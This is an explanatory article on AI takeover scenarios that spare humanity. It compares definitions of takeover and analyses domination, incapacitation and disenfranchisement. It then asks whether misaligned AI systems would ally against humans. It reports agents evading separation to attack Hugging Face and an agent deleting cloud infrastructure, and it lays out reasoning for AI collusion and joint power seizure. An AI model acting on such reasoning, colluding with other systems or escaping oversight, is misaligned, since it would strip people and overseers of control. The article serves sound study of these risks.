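# AI takeover without extermination: what a world run by a coalition of AI systems would leave to humans

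## What AI takeover means when nobody is exterminated

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that nobody controls seize effectively all power, against the intentions of the people who built them. A takeover need not end in human extinction, though many accounts of the risk do. The AI systems could hold power while billions of people live on, perhaps in comfort, with no say over the rules they live under or what becomes of the planet.

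A government of AI systems might hold elections, run opinion polls and answer complaints, but people would still have no say if their input never affected the outcome of a decision. A takeover that left the human species alive could also kill a large part of humanity and leave the rest to live under the new rulers.

### The basic terms

An AI system is a computer program that has learned most of its behaviour from data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Its core is a trained network called the model. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers allow. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. For example, it might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

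An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, even without malice. Suppose a company wants a system that satisfies customers, and trains it on customer ratings. The system may learn to pursue high ratings by any means that work, including ones that would appal the company.

A coalition of AI systems consists of several systems, possibly with different goals, that act together to gain or hold power. Like the parties in a coalition government, they can disagree about policy and still agree on whom to keep out of power. Copies of one model are a borderline case. They are a coalition if different work has given them different goals, but if they all pursue the same goal, they could equally be called a single system running in many places.

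### Where AI agents stand in late 2026

This kind of takeover has become less hypothetical now that AI agents can work alone for days and in groups of hundreds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures an agent by its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds half the time. METR's latest results were published on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

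The gains are largest on work with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. OpenAI's internal figures, which cover real research assignments, are also lower than the week-long horizon would suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents finished without help 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

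Agents have also begun to act together without permission. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents made contact with one another despite measures to keep them apart, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face, TechCentral.ie reported in *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), has since described how such a swarm might gain control of an AI company and the systems it builds next. If governments and armies depended on those systems, the swarm could "seize hard power". Steckler (2026) quotes and disputes this passage in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. Steckler takes the escapes and hacks seriously, but doubts that they are early steps towards rogue AI overthrowing governments by military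 force. However, people also use "takeover" to mean things other than military overthrow, and their definitions differ considerably.

### Three definitions

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the most warlike of them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He doesn't count subtle manipulation or leaving people less informed as defeat, though manipulation can be a means to it. In his scenario, AI systems recruit human allies with deceit, threats and sincere promises of better treatment later. Enslavement and containment leave people alive, so even this definition includes outcomes without extermination. Karnofsky expects that after a defeat the world would, by default, run entirely on whatever goals the AI systems happened to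 have.

The essay treats AI systems that coordinate as one side in a conflict, whoever owns them. A balance of power between companies or governments is therefore little reassurance, because the outcome depends on the total number and resources of the AI systems relative to those of humans. Karnofsky supports this with a rough calculation that assumes only human-level ability. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, the computers that trained the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

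Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, defined takeover differently in 2023. He separates dying from having a bad future, and treats takeover as one kind of bad future, in which the world is governed by AI systems that do not share our values. This definition does not require force. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reprints the list of outcomes to which Christiano attached probabilities. Takeover and mass death overlap in the list, but a takeover may spare most people, and a war may kill most people without a takeover. Takeover includes the case where the systems that humans build behave well but go on to build smarter successors that do not. The list has a separate entry for other ways to ruin the future irreversibly, such as "creating a permanent dystopia".

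The phrase "share our values" makes Christiano's wording imprecise. Humans disagree about values, and an AI system might care about some of what people care about and be indifferent to the rest. Some worlds will therefore be hard to classify, however much we know about them.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave the most exact definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which estimates how many people would die in one. The AI systems must be strongly misaligned, meaning that they go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other human group controls them. They must also seize effectively all the power of civilisations that began on Earth. If humans kept a fifth of that power, it would not count as a takeover, but it presumably still would if they kept only minor local authority, such as a village council's control over footpaths.

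Greenblatt excludes two cases from the definition. Power that AI systems acquire by paying or trading with humans does not count, as long as the AI systems largely keep their side of the deals. An outcome also does not count if "digital post-humans", such as emulated minds (working software copies of people's brains), hold an appreciable share of the power. The reason seems to be that power held by such minds has not clearly left humanity.

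### Four test cases

Applying the definitions to particular worlds shows how the definitions differ. In all four worlds below, most people are alive and have no say.

- **One ruler.** A single AI system escapes its developer's control and takes over governments, armies and power grids. People keep their homes and have enough to eat.
- **Rival rulers.** Dozens of AI systems with different goals have slipped out of human control and divided the world between them. They compete hard with one another, and no human institution can compete with any of them.
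- **A dictator.** One person commands AI systems that do the work of the army, the police and the civil service, and that obey every order.
- **A sale.** Nobody attacks anybody. Firms, ministries and households sign over one decision after another to AI systems, on terms they like, until no important decision remains in human hands.

| World | AI systems kill, enslave or contain everyone | AI systems that do not share our values govern | Misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power |
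|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | Yes, if force backs its rule | Yes, unless it shares our values | Yes |
| Rival rulers | Yes, if force keeps humans out | Yes, unless they share our values | Yes |
| A dictator | No | No | No |
| A sale | No | Yes, unless the buyers share our values | No, if the buyers keep the deals |

A world with one ruler is mostly easy to classify, but the definitions disagree when that ruler is a benevolent usurper. Such a system might seize power against its developer's wishes because it cares about people and thinks it can look after them better than they look after themselves. Under Greenblatt's wording, this is a takeover, since the developer did not intend it and nobody controls the system. Under Christiano's, it is not, or not clearly. Under Karnofsky's, the answer depends on what the system does when people resist. "Defeat" is the wrong word if the system has persuaded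 everyone to accept its rule and never needs to contain anybody.

The number of AI systems in charge matters very little to whether a takeover has occurred, even if the systems are rivals. Christiano and Greenblatt both write of AI systems in the plural, and Greenblatt considers systems that race one another for industrial resources and fail to coordinate. This is still a takeover because together they hold all the power. Karnofsky's definition also covers this case, but the argument that AI systems could win a conflict with humans relies on the systems coordinating against them.

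Rival AI rulers might shut humans out of power without forming a coalition, because each of them outcompetes every human institution. They might also fight over nearly everything else but cooperate to keep humans from regaining power, which would make them a coalition for that purpose. European empires that were rivals across much of the world did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African coasts without any African ruler taking part.

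All three definitions leave out a human dictator empowered by AI, though to everybody else life under one might feel much the same as life under AI rule. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize power this way. Leaders of an institution might have an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone might plant secret, hard-to-detect loyalties in AI systems, or a few people might gain exclusive access to AI abilities that make a coup possible.

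Secret loyalty shows why Greenblatt's definition requires that no other human group controls the system. An AI system that secretly serves one executive is acting against the intentions of the company that built it, so on a loose reading it is misaligned. The requirement excludes this case because a human still decides what happens. A reader commenting on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* notes that whether the damage is permanent then depends on one particular person's psychology. Over time, this can turn into rule by AI if a dictator becomes a figurehead who signs whatever the AI systems draft and can no longer overrule or replace them.

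The definitions disagree most about the sale. Christiano's depends on who governs at the end, so it includes a world that humans sold piece by piece, as long as the new owners do not share human values. Karnofsky's excludes such a sale because no force is used. Greenblatt's excludes it only if the AI systems keep their promises, which people may not learn for years. If AI systems bought control of the world's farms and power stations in return for a generous pension for every human, then stopped paying once nobody could make them, Greenblatt's exclusion would no longer apply, and the purchase would count as a stage in a takeover.

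Humans can also lose power gradually, without any identifiable bargain. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation to function. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, that need disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their labour. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier, and anyone who refuses to replace people falls behind competitors who do. No AI system in this account has to seek power or conspire with another. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this process with the sudden loss of control in most takeover stories, and their term "gradual disempowerment"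 describes it better than "takeover" does.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, describes a growing view in Silicon Valley that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI "gently, and by choice". Versions of the view range from a "Night Watchman" to a "God". Parekh rejects it and would rather see billions of AI systems working for eight billion people. In a voluntary handover, the AI systems don't seize power, and they are not misaligned as long as they do what the people who gave them control intended. If they stopped doing so and refused to step down, the handover would have become a takeover.

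## Three ways humans could lose power

The definitions of takeover describe who ends up with power, but not what humans lose when AI systems gain it. Writers on the subject often treat the answer as obvious. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that misaligned AI systems will try to disempower humanity because doing so would help them achieve a wide range of goals. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, instead supposes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and that their goals will include no respect for human flourishing. He then asks what humans would lose, and finds three different things.

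### Power over people and power to act

"Power" here can mean power-over or power-to. Power-over is, roughly, the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. For example, a hermit with an axe and a vegetable garden has some power-to but no power-over.

Living under someone else's power is not always a loss. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills, careers and wellbeing, so it would be odd to say that the coach has disempowered them. Power-over becomes a loss when it is illegitimate, which Bales calls domination. He stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but one plausible sign is that its holder can use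 it against people's interests or without responding to them.

Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, the ability to do things. The ability that matters most here is building a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, making friends, and finding something worthwhile to do. AI systems incapacitate people when they undermine that ability.

Disenfranchisement is the loss, by humanity as a whole, of whatever influence humans would otherwise have had over the direction of civilisation. Any human influence counts, even the whims of a single tyrant, so a dictator with an obedient AI army leaves almost everyone without a say but does not disenfranchise humanity. AI systems could also manipulate what people want and believe, and so steer civilisation while people still make the decisions. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

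### Power that nobody uses

Philosophers disagree about whether power has to be used to dominate someone. In the republican tradition it does not, so a slave is dominated even if his master never gives an order. Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known living defender, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party interfering to act in line with people's interests as they themselves judge them.

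If AI systems become as powerful as Bales supposes, domination in this sense follows almost directly, because they could control people if they wished and ignore any pressure to consider human interests. He allows that a coalition of AI systems might be an exception if it set up institutions that limit what its members can do to humans, perhaps because some members care about human flourishing and others do not. This is unlikely on his working assumption that none of them care.

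It is less clear whether AI systems would use their power over people. Bales therefore focuses on exercised domination and takes no position on whether unused power is also a loss.

### Why a gain for AI systems need not be a loss for humans

A simple argument for human disempowerment runs like this:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others, probably including humans, will lose it.

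The first premise is true of domination, which requires someone to dominate, but false of power-to. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, and so able to do many new things, but the patients also gain power-to because they are alive and healthy.

The second premise is about power-to. People expect AI systems to seek power because money, computers and energy are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. That is a reason to expect AI systems to become able to do more, but not a reason to expect them to rule anyone. The conclusion does not follow, because "power" means power-over in the first premise and power-to in the second.

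### Two arguments that avoid the mistake

Bales repairs the argument in two ways, both of which depend on how broadly scoped the AI systems' goals are. A goal is broadly scoped if it covers long periods and large scales. For example, a stock-trading system might aim to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The same system might instead have a narrowly scoped goal, such as advising on one particular trade within the next minute.

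The first repaired argument goes through power over people:

1. AI systems will seek and gain power-to.
2. Power over people is a means to power-to, since people can do useful work and can also get in the way.
3. So AI systems may well gain power over people.
4. They would use it for their own ends and not for people's benefit, which makes it illegitimate.
5. So AI systems may well dominate people.
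6. If their goals are broadly scoped, they may also incapacitate and disenfranchise people.

The second premise holds only while human labour is useful to AI systems or human resistance is a threat to them, and the argument is simplest if force serves AI systems better than trade. The fourth premise depends on what legitimacy requires. On one view that Allen discusses, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them. On another, it is enough that they benefit. An AI system that pays people good wages purely because it wants the work done would be dominating them on the first view but not on the second. Bales leans towards the first view, so he would call this domination and then weigh the harm against the wages.

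The scope of an AI system's goals matters at the sixth step. A system with modest aims could hire the workers it needs and keep humans away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Daily life could go on, and the system would have no reason to care where civilisation was heading. A system with unbounded aims has a reason to extract as much work as it can. It might treat even minor human interference as a threat, because each disruption leaves its goal slightly less fulfilled. It would also seek to direct civilisation's resources towards that goal, which leaves little for humans to decide.

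The second repaired argument does without power over people:

1. AI systems will gain power-to, in part by acquiring resources such as land, minerals, money and factories.
2. Some ways of acquiring resources leave less for everyone else.
3. Using power also changes the world that others have to live in.
4. AI systems with broadly scoped goals would never have enough.
5. So they may well take or alter what humans need, both for a decent life and for a civilisation of their own.

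The second premise includes the word "some" because a new mining technique can increase the supply for everybody, unlike theft or buying up a limited stock. For the third premise, Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that a person who plants trees or poisons forests decides what later generations will live with. The argument does not require AI systems to want anything from people or fear anything they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave an extreme version, remarking that an AI system might neither hate nor love you but have other uses for your atoms. Bales calls the thought chilling and the assumptions behind it disputable.

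Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly scoped goals. But many systems with narrow goals might do the same damage in two ways. If each took a little, together they could strip the world of what people need. Or, if a coalition could seize control easily, its members might sign a binding contract to do so and use that control to serve all their goals, however modest. Bales thinks the contract would require very strong assumptions about the systems' power and coordination. He otherwise leaves the question of how many systems would interact to other work, so his account is least developed for coalitions.

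### Losing one kind of power and keeping another

The three losses often arrive together in stories about AI takeover, but they can come apart.

| World | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live in comfort under an AI ruler that nobody can check | Yes | No | Yes, unless the ruler carries out what people decide |
| People run Earth, and AI systems run the rest of the galaxy | No, if humans can deter an attack | No | Yes |
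| People are destitute, but their votes still decide policy | No, if the state can restrain AI systems | Yes | No |

Some people have welcomed the first world. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that we would want to be the family pet. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account of domination to explain what is wrong with the idea. Even a kind owner who lets a dog roam the house can take that freedom away at any time.

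In Sparrow's view, we would not be free under a friendly AI system just because it interfered only in our interests, or only after asking what we wanted. Citizens are free under a government because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, generally assume that it could defeat any such check. Sparrow argues that even if its designers made sure it would never want to harm us, it could harm us if it wanted to, so we would still depend on its will. We would be free only if it could not act against our interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests later departed from our own.

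Domination of this kind would show in how people behaved. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects humans to fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it and would struggle to make plans while wondering how it might react.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but disputes that this must be bad. If such domination were bad, Luck points out, we would also have a reason to hope that there is no God, however good. Luck then compares two futures in which humanity grows decadent and fearful and plans to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one, the AI system cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI system can act against human interests, and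 it stops the attack. The second system dominates us, but it seems clearly the better one to have built. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons, and compares this power to that of parents over children.

Both sides agree that people can be dominated while living comfortably, but they disagree about how bad domination is. Luck's defence also covers only a ruler that interferes for the right reasons, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would do so. The defence gives little reassurance about misaligned AI systems that happen to treat people well.

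In the second world, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run their own affairs, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Bales describes two ways this could happen. The AI systems might have some minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy. Or humans might have weapons that could survive a first strike and do so much damage in retaliation that taking one more planet would not be worth the risk. Either way, people on Earth could flourish but would have no say in most of what civilisation did. Under Greenblatt's definition this would presumably still be a takeover, because one planet in a galaxy is much less than a fifth of the power.

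Bales isn't sure that this is disempowerment at all, since humans could still create a flourishing civilisation. He finds it hard to separate the label from the value of the outcome, because the word seems more reasonable the more undesirable the outcome is. The answer may also depend partly on when we ask. Humans can still choose a different future before anyone builds the AI systems, but once the systems exist, it might be just for them to have the larger say if they have moral status and far outnumber humans. It also matters whether the civilisation they build is morally good, and whether morality is insatiable, meaning that it requires vast resources to go to good ends wherever possible. If it is, one flourishing planet is a poor result, and much of the argument over whether such an outcome is an existential catastrophe rests on the same thought.

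Another reason for doubt is that disenfranchisement is the loss of influence humans would otherwise have had, and at present nobody has any influence over the galaxy. Humans in this world lose the prospect of that influence, and the value of that prospect depends on whether they would ever have gained the influence on their own.

In the third scenario, the reverse happens, and people become poor but keep political power. Poor people can have real political power. In India's first general election, in 1951–52, every adult could vote, and much of the electorate lived in deep poverty. In an AI version, AI systems buy up farmland, housing and energy while wages collapse, but elected governments still write the laws and command the police. People struggle to build a decent life but still shape what happens to civilisation. This combination may not last, because voters who decide policy could tax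 the AI systems or take the land back, and presumably would. If they tried and found that they could not, their votes would no longer decide much, and they would be disenfranchised as well as incapacitated.

### How much has to be true

Bales ends with the ten claims that matter most to the case for radical disempowerment. Four are about goals: some AI systems will be driven by goals, some of those goals will be broad in scope, humans will lack the control needed to make them compatible with human flourishing, and the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power. Three are about opportunity: some of these systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, they will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power. Three are about circumstances: AI systems must be able to gain power over humans while that power is still useful to them, force must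 work better for them than peaceful cooperation, and their gains in power-to must come at others' expense.

The ten claims together are neither necessary nor sufficient for radical disempowerment. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tend to take these claims seriously, and Bales grants that the case is relatively strong if their assumptions hold. But he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and regards the matter as unsettled. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

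Some of the ten claims look firmer now than they did in 2024. Agents that work for days towards a result are goal-driven in the argument's sense, and companies give them real responsibilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without permission, which is some evidence that humans lack full control over what such systems pursue. None of this shows that AI systems have broadly scoped goals, which do the most to turn domination into the other two losses. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task may want nothing more once the task is done.

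### Keeping control without controlling AI systems

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to go on doing, whereas most discussions of losing control are about losing control of AI systems. They think humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. In their view, power over things is only part of getting what one wants, since a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

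Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a fair lottery, because winning it is luck. They call whoever sets the goals an "entity", which may be a person, a company or humanity as a whole, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a "system". An entity is in control of a particular goal if it has a system available that can reliably achieve it. It can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another, even if the second is a step towards the first.

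Control has four requirements, and heating a house illustrates the first three. First, someone must be able to choose a temperature and change it later. Second, the heating needs a working control loop that measures the room's temperature, selects a response and carries it out. Third, it needs enough capacity for a blizzard as well as a mild evening, which the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Fourth, in a system with several parts, the goals of the parts must not work against the goal of the whole. Someone can meet these requirements without commanding every detail, as a shepherd with a good dog controls a flock without directing each sheep.

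Bales shows that AI systems can gain power without taking any from humans, and Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. In December 2025, for example, an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Customers lost control of whatever depended on the service, but Kiro gained no control over them. Chin and colleagues propose that organisations replacing workers with AI should do so in small, reversible steps and keep a fallback, and that society should avoid depending on a handful of suppliers.

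Incapacitation destroys people's ability to reliably get food, shelter and company, and to change their plans when circumstances change. Protecting that ability is therefore a good answer to incapacitation. If people have it, it matters much less who directs the AI systems.

Domination is harder for the definition to cover. The well-kept people in Sparrow's example set goals and achieve them day after day, so they seem to be in control, although their ruler could stop them at any moment. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "reliably" to context, so one could say that people reliably achieve a goal only if they could still do so after the ruler changed its mind. Requisite variety supports this reading, because a ruler that cuts off the electricity is a disturbance like a blizzard, and people who can neither resist the ruler nor do without electricity lack the capacity to cope. But this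 reading requires people to have either some check on AI systems or a great deal of independence from them. The definition would then cover domination, but it would lose much of the promise that humans could do without control over AI systems.

People may also limit their goals to what their rulers allow. Since control requires only that people can attain their goals, those who no longer want anything forbidden would appear to be fully in control. Chin and colleagues count it as a failure when someone's everyday goals drift away from their deeper ones, as when recommended videos radicalise a person who still wants a peaceful society. But that test would not detect a failure if the deeper goals had drifted too.

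For humanity as a whole, they define control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, which is nearly the opposite of disenfranchisement. Their example is the ozone layer, which gradually began to recover after scientists detected that it was thinning and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible. But several of the safeguards they suggest for this scale, such as stricter obligations for the most important AI companies, depend on governments that can still make and enforce rules. Their definition also has an odd result in the galaxy case. Humans confined to Earth would lack control over the galaxy, but they could count as fully in control again if they came to see it as unattainable and stopped setting goals for it.

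Chin and colleagues do not address situations in which other entities react strategically to what humans do, which they leave for further work. A coalition of AI systems that wanted to keep humans out of power would react this way, and might undo each safeguard as people built it.

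## Whether AI systems would side with each other against humans

A coalition of AI systems would be harder to stop than any one of its members, but AI systems would not form one just because they are all AI systems. Systems that different companies built for different purposes may want incompatible things, and some might do better by siding with people. The argument that they would join forces against humans needs five premises:

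1. Many capable AI systems will be misaligned.
2. They will gain more from seizing power together than from serving humans.
3. They will be able to find and trust one another.
4. They will be able to divide what they seize.
5. Humans will not be able to outbid them by offering some of the systems a better deal.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* defends most of this argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do, and mutually misaligned systems have goals that conflict with each other's as well as with ours. The post considers several such systems of similar ability and argues against the hope that people could stay in charge by playing them off against each other.

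### The balance of power

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, they might keep one another's systems in check, much as rival states stop any one of them from ruling the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this objection in detail in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), his review of a draft of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of "depraved agents" that competition holds in check. China, for example, has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and it probably seeks power, yet it has not taken over the world. Amazon's goals differ from society's, but society still steers the company more or less towards useful ends.

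In his 2022 essay on how AI could defeat humanity, Karnofsky considers the objection that a balance of power among AI systems would protect humans. He calls it a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI, but thinks it fails if AI systems want different things from humans and are willing to coordinate against us. A balance between the United States and China, for example, depends on American systems opposing Chinese ones. If both sets of systems would rather work together, neither country can rely on its own systems to counter the other's.

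Karnofsky's reply addresses how bad a coalition of AI systems would be, but leaves open how likely one is. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then works out who would win. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* calls the resulting story somewhat dramatic, since the systems conspire and set up a headquarters that people cannot reach.

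### Misalignment in many systems at once

Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that many different AI systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith answers that they have an obvious common cause of failure, which is that nobody may know how to align them. Similarly, railway axles broke in several countries in the 1840s because engineers did not yet understand metal fatigue. Even a partial solution could leave misalignment common if it works only on weaker systems or costs so much that the companies using it fall behind.

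AI systems could be misaligned at the same time without working together. In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith considers widespread misalignment very plausible. If it happens, he expects many systems to deceive people, though without a common plan from the start. He thinks active collaboration is possible but doesn't assume it.

Some systems may also be partly aligned, with at least some concern for people. One commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* expects these systems to form a natural coalition around that shared concern, and the rest to form a rival coalition out of necessity, like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The post's author concedes that this is a stronger view than the one the post was written to refute. But the Allies included the Soviet Union, which shows that coalitions can form between parties whose values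 have little in common. That makes it easier for humans to find partners, but also easier for misaligned AI systems to do so.

Companies also have a strong interest in building AI systems that serve them, and they will use other AI systems to supervise those systems. If they succeed, most AI systems will be loyal to their owners, and few will join a coalition against humans. People in general might still lose influence in an economy run by such companies, but not to AI systems acting together. A takeover by a coalition of AI systems therefore requires misaligned systems to be both numerous and powerful compared with systems that care about people or obey someone.

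### Gains from a joint seizure

A simple inequality shows what the premise about gains requires. Let *w* be how much a system values what it gets by continuing to serve humans, and *s* how much it values its share of a successful seizure. If the seizure succeeds with probability *p*, and failure leaves the system with nothing because people shut it down, then joining is worthwhile when

*p* × *s* > *w*, or equivalently *p* > *w* / *s*.

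A system that wants as many computers as possible might get a thousandth as many by working for humans as it would from a successful takeover. It would then join a takeover with any chance of success above one in a thousand, unless a better opportunity was likely to come later. A system that wants only to give good advice about one stock trade can already do almost everything it wants. If working for humans gives it 95% of what a successful takeover would, it should join only if the chance of success is above 95%.

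The binding contract to seize control that Bales describes fits the case where *p* is close to 1. Signing might then be the easiest way for even a system with modest goals to get its small task done, so a coalition could recruit far beyond the most ambitious systems. But the seizure would have to be nearly certain to succeed and take almost no effort, and the contract would have to bind members after they had won, when no human court could enforce it.

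The inequality also assumes that a system will do whatever serves its goal, but a misaligned system might still refuse some methods. Carlsmith notes, for instance, that developers might remove a system's tendency to harm people directly without stopping it from seeking power in other ways.

Another objection is that systems with conflicting goals have nothing to gain from cooperating. Suppose systems A and B each want to control the whole future, and humans will shut both down unless they cooperate with each other.

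| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rules | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B rules | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A's and B's payoffs added up to the same total in every row, anything good for A would be equally bad for B, and they would have no reason to cooperate. But both lose if humans shut them down. They would do better to overthrow humans and toss a coin for control of the world, which gives each of them an expected value of one half. So they could still ally even if their goals conflict almost completely.

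The table leaves out what humans get. If they also want the whole future, there are three rivals, and exactly one wins in each row. When any two can defeat the third and split the prize evenly, A gets half whether it sides with B or with humans. No partnership is stable. If A and B agree on half each, humans can offer A 60% and keep 40%, which leaves both better off. B can then offer humans 50%, and so on without end. Conflicting goals give AI systems no reason to prefer one another as allies, so an alliance against humans in particular has to come from something that makes humans worse partners.

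Human weakness might lead AI systems to side with each other. If humans are weak and two AI systems, A and B, are equally strong, then A would face a hard war if it sided with humans against B, but an easy win if it sided with B. On the other hand, humans who expect to lose everything might help A in return for a small share, whereas B would presumably want half.

If humans become as weak as the argument supposes, AI systems could easily defeat them but might have little need to, because they could get rich lawfully. They would also want stable property rights to protect their wealth from one another. A system that helped to rob humans would set a dangerous precedent, since newer systems will one day make it obsolete too. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be 80 themselves.

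Bales notes that trade can discourage war because war would interrupt it. Research he cites suggests that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, but that trade with many countries can raise it because each partner becomes easier to replace. If the same is true of AI, trade would do more to keep the peace in a world with one advanced system than in a world with enough systems to form a coalition.

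The argument from property rights also has a gap. AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting ours, as the European empires at the Berlin Conference recognised one another's claims but not those of Africans. AI systems also may not get rich lawfully if people can always train a competitor to do the same work for less. In that case *w* is small, and a seizure looks more attractive.

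### Finding and trusting one another

Joint gains are not enough to make AI systems cooperate if each expects the others to betray it. According to Bales, whether they would cooperate depends partly on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires and whether they have better ways of cooperating with one another than with humans. Two such ways come up often. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* discusses both but argues that an alliance could form without either.

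One argument that AI systems would side with each other relies on how they reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players are exact copies facing the same choice with the same information, they will act the same way, so the only possible results are mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal. A player that takes this into account will cooperate. Logical decision theory is a family of theories on which agents should reason this way, treating a decision as the output of a procedure that others may also be running.

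The post's author expects superintelligent systems to converge on the same best way of reasoning, even if their goals differ. They could then make a deal without communicating. Humans would be left out because they reason differently and cannot predict what the systems will do. The author compares this to police questioning three suspects separately. Two who know each other well invent matching alibis, and the third, a stranger to both, tells a story that doesn't fit.

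The case of exact copies is weak support for this conclusion. Systems with different training, information and computing power might reason well in different ways, and each would have to be confident that the others reasoned as it did. A system that misjudged another might be shut down, while the one that betrayed it was rewarded.

AI systems could also inspect each other's code to check that a promise is sincere. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with doubts about this, and the person asking the question compares it to humans building trust by looking at each other's brain scans. The code of a modern AI system consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read in full. An AI system might learn to read them, but it would also need access. Companies have little reason to open their systems to a competitor's, though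 they have strong reason to inspect their own.

Methods for building trust between AI systems would often help people trust those systems too. If one system can prove to another that it will keep a promise, it can probably prove the same thing to a human, and a tool that reveals a system's real goals to its allies could also reveal them to its owner. So it would be surprising if trust between AI systems became easy while alignment stayed very hard. The exception is a method that only a mind much more intelligent than a human's could use, because people would have to rely on an AI system to tell them the result.

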